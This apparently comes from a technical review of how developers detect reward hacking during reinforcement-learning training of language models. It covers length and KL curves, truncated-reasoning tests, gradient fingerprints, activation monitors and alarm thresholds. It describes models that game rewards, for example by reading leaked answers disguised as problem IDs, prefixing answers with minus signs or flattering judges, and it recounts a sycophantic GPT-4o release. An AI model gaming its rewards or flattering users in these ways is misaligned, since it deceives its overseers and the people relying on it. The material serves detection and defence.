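Some detectors attributed the reward hacking to length. In the VerInstruct run that rewarded particular words, two versions of Claude Code described the exploit as length inflation or length optimisation. Answers may have grown in that run, but these descriptions don't measure length. On HealthBench, Claude Code with Claude Haiku attributed the exploit in the self-praise run to length inflation and put the onset 302 steps too early. If answers were already growing then, the growth could have been harmless, or the policy could have been exploiting a bias in the supposedly clean judge.

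### Length and KL in matched runs

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, but put the correct answer in each of one copy's prompts, disguised as a problem ID. That copy learned to use the ID while writing reasoning that looked like an ordinary solution, and it failed when the researchers replaced the ID with a wrong answer.

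Response length and the KL loss moved in similar ways in both runs, so neither could be used to tell which model was hacking. This is better evidence than a curve from one failed run, because the hack is known and there is a healthy run for comparison. However, the evidence consists of curves, without a fixed alarm rule or error rates. It also covers one kind of hack, which gives the policy no incentive to write more or less than an honest solver. A reward model that overrates long answers would probably produce a clearer difference in length.

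*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares the lengths of hacking and honest responses from the same policy. It uses the same mathematics loophole and AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions where a model can guess the right option after faulty reasoning.

| Task and training step | Words in hacking responses | Words in honest responses |
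|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, step 5 | 299 | 288 |
| Mathematics, step 10 | 282 | 292 |
| Logic, step 5 | 441 | 431 |
| Logic, step 10 | 410 | 394 |

The averages differ by about 4% at most, and in mathematics the direction of the difference reverses between the two steps, so a length threshold could not usefully separate the responses. Neither comparison covers perplexity.

### Reward statistics in image generation

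Simple statistics also gave unclear results in a test on an image generator rather than a language model. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo against four reward models. Human experts found that one, HPS, was causing reward hacking from step 200, with images showing oversaturated colours and striped distortions. The researchers generated 50 images for a single prompt at each checkpoint and calculated the mean, standard deviation and KL divergence for each reward.

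| Measure | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean HPS reward | 0.256 | 0.253 | 0.245 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
| KL for HPS | 9.2 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| KL for CLIP | 5.5 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| KL for ICT | 6.0 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| KL for HP | 4.8 | 14.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 11.3 |

The mean and the standard deviation showed no clear break at step 200. KL rose sharply for all four rewards at once, so it did not show which one was responsible. At step 300, the KL for HPS was lower than before the hacking began, so a developer who checked only that step could have concluded that the run was fine.

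The KL here has a separate value for each reward, so it appears to compare distributions of reward scores. It is not the divergence between two models' token probabilities, so its spike is not evidence about KL curves in language-model training. The statistics also depend on the prompts, which is probably a problem for language models too. At step 300, the mean CLIP reward ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 across three prompts. If the prompts differ between checkpoints, part of any change comes from the prompts.

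### How early the reasoning becomes sufficient

Because length had failed, Wang, Joshi and colleagues measured how much of the written reasoning a model needs before it can earn the reward. A model that has read the answer in the prompt may write a full solution but need very little of it. The test has four steps:

1. Cut the reasoning off at several points, such as after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
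2. Add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
3. Estimate the average reward of these early answers at each point. In mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers each time.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.

These made-up results show the difference:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
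|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest response | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| Hacking response | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The alarm threshold is the policy's average area before training. In the matched mathematics runs, the area rose sharply for one model as it began to hack and stayed flat for the other. The test detected hacks in the responses of a single trained model with an F1 near 1.0 in mathematics and about 0.6 in code. A monitor that read the reasoning reached about 0.7 in mathematics and less than 0.1 in code.

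The test also detected an exploit that barely changed the reasoning. In another experiment, the automatic check accepted any negative number as correct, and the policy learned to put a minus sign before its final answer. Its early answers were also negative, so they earned the reward too.

A high area doesn't always mean hacking, because a policy that has become better at solving a type of problem may also reach the answer earlier in its reasoning. The threshold would then produce false alarms. The threshold also assumes that the starting model does not hack. The test can only find exploits that take less reasoning than the task, so it may miss a policy that solves the problem properly and then adds flattery for the judge. The test also needs written reasoning to cut. One small coding model learned to skip its reasoning entirely, although a length curve should have shown that change.

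Wang, Pham and colleagues later tried the test on checkpoints where hacking was present but not yet dominant. In mathematics, its F1 score was at most 0.53 in the early steps. The test may therefore be better at confirming an established hack than at finding one that is still spreading.

### Gradients and activations

In their own method, Wang, Pham and colleagues compute the gradient of each response's log-probability, which is the direction in which the weights would move to make that response more probable. They compute this gradient for small sets of added weights in five layers, then compress it into a list of 1,024 numbers called the fingerprint. A clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups. An AI model then reads 16 responses from each group and decides which group is hacking.

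In mathematics, the training step made a large difference:

| Method | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient fingerprints | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Clusters of internal activations | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

These are F1 scores. The method did best while honest responses were still common. By step 20, about 92% of responses were hacks, and the clustering failed because it tends to form groups of similar size. A developer who first ran the test late in training could therefore get a poor result because most responses were already hacks. F1 is also hard to compare across checkpoints because it depends on how common hacking is. When 92% of responses are hacks, a detector that flags every response has an F1 of 0.96 for hacking.

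The researchers also used the fingerprints to choose training data. They sampled responses that earned the reward from a partly hacked mathematics model, then fine-tuned the model on those the fingerprints classified as honest. Accuracy without the exploit rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 35.0% when the truncated-reasoning test chose the responses and 32.0% when they were chosen at random. Training on clean prompts from the start gave 48.4%, so the filter recovered only part of the loss. Fingerprints also take much longer to compute than a length curve, averaging 2.8 minutes per response in one test.

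Activation monitors read a model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, as it writes, so they can flag reward hacking before the response is complete. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one copy of each of three models on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into simpler features, and then a linear classifier to tell the two copies apart. The classifier's F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 on further copies whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples, with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers used as the correct labels.

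Wilhelm and colleagues' result looks much better than that of the linear classifier in the mathematics experiment, but the tasks were different. Their classifier learned to separate two models with different training data, so it may partly detect traces of that data. The mathematics classifier had to separate hacking and honest responses from a single policy, which is closer to what a developer needs during reinforcement learning. Wilhelm and colleagues' signal was strongest early in the reasoning in Llama and late in Qwen, so a monitor that checks only one part of a response could work in one model and fail in another. They did not compare the signal with length, KL or perplexity.

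Two earlier proposals concern RLHF. *InfoRM* (2024) trains a reward model to compress its internal representation of a response, and treats outliers in that compressed space as a sign of over-optimisation. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tracks the drop in the magnitude of the policy's activations across its final layer, and links an excessive increase in this drop to reward hacking. Wang, Pham and colleagues mention both as ways to reduce hacking, but caution that such methods may be less effective on reasoning tasks. They tested neither, so the scores above can't be used to rank these two methods against gradient fingerprints or the truncated-reasoning test.

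### How detectors vary with the source of the data

A detector that works on one dataset may do much worse on another. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 public datasets in a common format and tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six of the datasets. Without special training, the models read each prompt and response and estimated the probability of reward hacking. Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain long records of agents using tools. The table below shows results for the five models that covered all six datasets. Its last column applies the formula from the beginning of this section, with sensitivity calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates.

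| Detector | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on other sources | False-positive rate | Correct alarms if 5% of responses are hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 82.5% | 95.9% | 2.2% | 68% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 80.2% | 96.1% | 3.5% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.2% | 91.9% | 6.4% | 42% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.2% | 88.3% | 6.2% | 40% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 83.0% | 73.6% | 35.3% | 11% |

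About half the examples in this test are hacks, so its accuracy figures are a poor guide to the share of alarms that would be correct where hacking is rare. Four of the five detectors were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the tool-use records than on the other sources. The fifth, GPT-5 Nano, did better on them, so the ranking of the detectors depends on the source. The tool-use records also differ from the other sources in length, task and labelling, so the results do not show that tool use itself makes hacking harder to detect.

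Trained detectors did not work reliably on kinds of data they had not been trained on. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on five of six sources at a time and tested it on the sixth. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a hacking example a higher score than an honest one. Fine-tuning raised the average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895, but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on one source, School of Reward Hacks. A detector trained on open-ended responses scored 0.997 on new open-ended responses but 0.445, slightly worse than chance, on multiple-choice ones.

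Detection performance also depended on what text the detector was shown. Removing the policy's reasoning from the records raised the original Qwen3.5-4B's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller set. A developer who uses a published detector therefore needs to check its error rates on labelled responses from their own runs, in the format the detector will receive.

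## Diagnosing a training run from several signals

A developer watching a live run seldom has labelled examples of hacking to compare it with. They must use the training curves and saved checkpoints to decide whether to continue, return to an earlier checkpoint, fix the reward or fix the software. The same pattern in the curves can have several possible causes that call for different choices, so the developer needs a further check to tell them apart.

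### Comparing checkpoints on equal terms

The statistics in a training log come from whichever prompts each step drew. A fair comparison of checkpoints needs a fixed set of held-out prompts, with the same chat template, sampling settings, length limit and answer parser every time. The starting model should go through the same procedure.

Verma's field guide gives examples of misleading evaluation scores. One trained model looked broken when the evaluation cut its responses off at 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, thinking mode off and a stricter parser, it scored 90.5% on school mathematics, against 89.5% for its starting model. Another model showed an apparent gain of 16.7 points on AIME 2024, or five of the 30 problems, when it always chose its most probable token, but it lost 23.6 points with thinking mode on. A search agent scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions, with a 95%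 margin of error of about 16 points, and 55.6% on 500 questions, with a margin of about 4.4 points.

More test questions reduce the noise in measuring one checkpoint, but only repeated training runs show how much a recipe's results vary. Verma calculates that if the standard deviation between seeds is five points, detecting a five-point gain takes about 16 runs of each version, and detecting a two-point gain takes nearly 100. Few teams can do that many runs, so a small improvement after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked.

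### An invented run

The run below is invented. A developer trains a chat model against a learned reward and samples answers to 500 fixed prompts at four checkpoints. Human readers compare each answer with the starting model's, and the quality score is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the checkpoint's answer. The last column gives the range across four earlier runs that used the same settings and produced good models.

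| | Start | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Healthy runs, step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.9–1.2 |
| Quality score | 50% | 60% | 61% | 52% | 35% | 62–66% |
| Mean length (tokens) | 200 | 240 | 360 | 380 | 400 | 230–290 |
| Standard deviation of length | 90 | 95 | 110 | 70 | 30 | 90–120 |
| Total KL (nats) | 0 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 48.0 | 5.0–7.5 |
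| KL per token (nats) | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.020–0.028 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.60–0.75 |
| Answers with heavy repetition | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4% | 22% | 1–2% |

KL per token is the total divided by the mean length. The quality scores have a margin of error of about four points.

By step 200, most of the curves had moved and the model had improved. It had clearly collapsed by step 800. Deciding whether to stop was difficult at step 400, when the reward had risen by another 0.5 and the answers were 50% longer, but readers liked them no better than before. Waiting for the clearer evidence at step 600 would have meant 200 more steps of training and a worse model.

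### Alarm limits from healthy runs

Practitioners publish rules of thumb for such decisions. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) treats a KL divergence above 0.5 as a warning and above 1.0 as a reason to stop, and advises investigating if mean length moves more than 30% from the starting model's. Verma suggests an entropy floor of 0.10 as a starting point. Both say that the right values vary.

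These limits would work poorly on the invented run. Total KL was far above 1.0 at step 200, when the model was improving, and KL per token was only 0.12 even after the collapse. Entropy never reached the floor. The length rule would correctly trigger an investigation at step 400, but it would also trigger one in any healthy run whose answers grew from 200 tokens to more than 260.

Setting limits from a team's own healthy runs avoids the problem of units, but a few runs give only a rough limit. If the limit is the most extreme value among m healthy runs, a new healthy run has a 1 in m + 1 chance of exceeding it, because each of the m + 1 runs is equally likely to be the most extreme. With four earlier runs, the chance of a false alarm is 20% for one signal at one checkpoint.

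Watching more signals makes false alarms more likely. Suppose each signal has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 checkpoints, and all the errors are independent. A healthy run then has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm with one signal, and a 99.8% chance with six. Real curves move together, so the true figure is lower, but still much higher than 5%.

A better alarm limit covers all signals and steps of a run at once. For each healthy run, the developer measures how many standard deviations each signal is from the average of the other healthy runs at the same step. The limit is the largest deviation found in any of these runs. With m healthy runs, a new healthy run then has about a 1 in m + 1 chance of raising any alarm, so a 5% false alarm rate would take 19 healthy runs.

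Repeated testing also affects stopping rules based on benchmarks. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a PPO run that was set to stop early if scores on any of several benchmarks began to fall. The more benchmarks such a rule includes, the sooner noise alone will end a run. The final model's scores had hardly fallen, which was likely given the stopping rule.

### When stopping pays

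Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested how useful alarms are on real runs. They matched 100 failed runs with 200 healthy ones. A run counted as failed if it visibly broke down, for example through a KL blow-up or a collapse in reward. Each monitor checked a run at up to four points, with its threshold set to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs.

The best monitor, a set of decision trees trained on statistics of the curves, caught 41% of the failures. Language models that also read the run's configuration and code caught 22–36%. A simple KL threshold caught 51%, but 38 of the failures had been defined using KL.

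Stopping a run whenever the decision trees raised an alarm would have saved 20% of a run's budget for each failed run and lost 17% for each healthy one, so it saves compute overall only if more than 46% of runs fail. This calculation leaves out the compute a team would have used after the failure, so a team that tends to leave broken runs going would save more. Reward hacking may be harder to catch than these failures because it doesn't always cause a breakdown.

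The later a false alarm stops a run, the more compute it can waste. Aphale and Liu point out that stopping at step 150 instead of step 400 saves 62.5% of the compute. But if the alarm was false and the developer starts again from the beginning, the 150 steps are wasted. Stopping therefore saves compute on average only if the alarm has more than a 150/400, or 37.5%, chance of being right. When failures are rare, most alarms are less likely than that to be right. Saving a checkpoint and pausing wastes much less compute, because the run can resume.

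Verma recommends saving a checkpoint when entropy alone is low, and stopping the run only if rewards have also lost their spread and held-out results are not improving. This recommendation has no measured error rates. It also requires a held-out evaluation, which can be slow. In one of Verma's search-agent set-ups, an evaluation took 68 minutes and a training step about 50 seconds. Evaluating every 100 steps would add 82% to the run's duration, and every 500 steps 16%. Signals that are quick to compute can help determine when an extra evaluation is worth the time.

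### From pattern to cause

| Pattern | Rival causes | Check that best separates them | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and reward up, quality flat | The reward overrates length; it overrates something else; the quality score misses a real gain | Compare rewards and readers' choices at matched length | Go back and repair the reward, or continue if readers confirm a gain |
| Length up, reward flat | The loss or KL term favours long answers; the model is trying longer methods that do not pay yet | Plot length separately for good and bad answers to the fixed prompts | Repair the software, or continue for a set number of steps |
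| Total KL up, KL per token flat | The answers are longer; drift has grown but predictable extra text dilutes it | Measure KL over the first 100 tokens | Continue, or treat it as drift and measure quality |
| Entropy and length down | The model is more efficient; it has lost its reasoning or variety | Sample many answers to hard fixed prompts | Continue, or go back and change the training settings |
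| All signals flat, quality down | The evaluation changed; the policy found a narrow exploit; the generator has old weights | Run the starting model through the current evaluation | Repair the evaluation, or read the highest-scoring rollouts and test the software |

### Rising length and reward

Splitting answers by length range, as Singhal and colleagues do, would not show whether readers value the longer answers at step 400 of the invented run. The developer therefore samples 16 answers per prompt from the checkpoints at steps 200 and 400, and pairs answers across the two checkpoints that are closest in length.

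If the reward gain shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05 at matched length, readers have no preference between earlier and later answers, and quality is also flat at natural length, the reward model is likely scoring longer answers too highly. The developer should go back to step 200 and repair the reward. If a gain of 0.4 remained at matched length and readers still had no preference, the policy would probably be exploiting something else, and a length penalty wouldn't fix the main flaw. If readers preferred the later answers, the original quality score failed to detect an improvement, and going back would lose it.

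Reading the answers on which the reward model and human readers disagree most can reveal a flaw in the reward model. When Zheng and colleagues did this with their English reward model, they found that it preferred a confident but inaccurate reply about an Iraqi dish to one that asked for more information. For GRPO, von Csefalvay (2026) also recommends tracking the correlation between length and reward within each group of rollouts.

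Sometimes a length penalty is enough. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) describes a GRPO run in which a model began to produce long reasoning in its concise mode. Penalizing responses longer than roughly 2,500–3,000 tokens controlled the length and kept the gains in mathematics, though the note gives no scores.

In Verma's search agent, length was a symptom of a problem with the reward, which added points for behaviour such as using retrieved text, whether or not the answer was right. Between steps 500 and 1,000, average held-out accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training score rose to about 0.50. By step 1,302, responses were hitting the length limit. Doubling the limit only delayed the collapse, which returned by step 1,416.

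The eventual repair made the behaviour terms depend on correctness:

$$r=F+F\,\sigma(F)\,B$$

F measures how much the answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 1, and B is the sum of the bonuses and penalties for behaviour. If F is 0, B has no effect, and if F is 1, B counts at 73% of its value. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. But the formula also cancels penalties on wrong answers, so a failed attempt with twenty needless searches scores the same as one with a single search. On hard questions, where most attempts fail, the penalties would rarely apply.

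### Rising length without more reward

If reward stays flat while answers grow, there is little reward gain for matched-length scoring to explain. It is more useful to compare length growth in correct and wrong answers, because the two kinds of growth may need opposite fixes. Verma blames growing length on a loss that averages over all tokens in a batch, and recommends either averaging within each response first or using Dr. GRPO. Averaging within each response divides by response length, which is the step Dr. GRPO removes. This division could help if correct answers are growing, but would make growth in wrong answers worse. When Verma adopted per-response averaging, the run gave its first stable reward signal, but the reward had changed at the same time.

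Treating the symptom can also make a training run worse. The developer's log *Iteration 30 solve RL collapse* describes a model whose outputs began to grow after about 5,000 steps, until they hit a limit of 1,024 tokens. The first experiments had excluded truncated outputs from the updates, so training did not discourage them. The developer then added a penalty for repetition, and the model began to produce gibberish.

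If neither the loss nor the KL term favours longer responses, waiting may be justified. Verma found that metrics trailed improvements in the model by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so ten flat steps are weak evidence that training has stalled. A developer can decide in advance how long to wait and check the share of groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward. If nearly all groups do, waiting will not help, and the developer will need to change the prompts or use a more graded reward.

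### Rising total KL

Between steps 200 and 400 of the invented run, total KL rose by 2.4 nats while KL per token stayed at 0.020. If KL over the first 100 tokens is also unchanged, the 120 extra tokens explain the rise, and the rise in KL is no reason to stop training beyond the concern about length. If KL over those first 100 tokens has risen, the developer should treat the change as drift and measure quality.

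Strengthening the KL penalty in the first case could hold back useful learning. Software that adjusts the penalty to keep total KL near a target would automatically strengthen it whenever answers got longer.

### Falling entropy and length

In Verma's first attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps and outputs shrank to about four tokens, a collapse that needs no further check to confirm. When the drops are smaller, the developer can sample, say, 64 answers to each hard prompt and count the problems the model solves at least once. That count should be about the same as before if the model has become more efficient, and lower if it has lost useful variety.

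The right response also depends on what the model is for. In one comparison by Verma, first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. Verma calculates that confirming differences this small would take dozens of runs. If they are real, the new model is better for users who see one answer, so going back to the earlier model would discard a good final model. But the new model is a worse starting point for more reinforcement learning, and continuing to train it could waste the rest of the budget.

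Restoring entropy does not guarantee learning. Verma stopped the bug-fixing model's collapse with a small KL penalty and a clipping method that limits the updates most likely to reduce entropy. Four revisions later, training was stable to step 146, but reward had levelled off. Verma concluded that the tasks were too hard for the model. Most revisions changed several settings at once, so it is unclear which change solved which problem.

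### Falling quality behind flat curves

When only the quality score falls, the first step should be to run the current evaluation on the starting model. If its score has fallen too, something in the evaluation has changed, such as the chat template or the answer parser. Fixing that takes little work, whereas retraining would waste a run and leave the fault in place.

The software can still be at fault if the starting model's score has not changed. RLHF Book's *RL Implementation & Practice* describes silent implementation mistakes, such as wrong masking and stale caches, as the hardest bugs in this kind of training. Verma lists a bug in which the trainer's new weights never reach the generator, without an error. The starting model then keeps generating the rollouts, so their length, reward and repetition stay flat while the saved checkpoint changes. Comparing the trainer's and generator's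 log-probabilities on the same text would expose this bug.

The remaining possibility is an exploit too narrow to move the averages. A second reward model can help find it. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one and scored it with both. A gap between the scores shows that the policy is exploiting quirks of one reward model. This test would not detect a bias that both halves of the data share, such as a preference for flattery, so someone still has to read the highest-scoring answers.

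The quality score can also miss the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. As Lambert recounts, the training run had looked healthy, offline benchmarks were good, and users in comparison tests preferred the new model. A reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards. Expert testers had said the model felt off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released it anyway.
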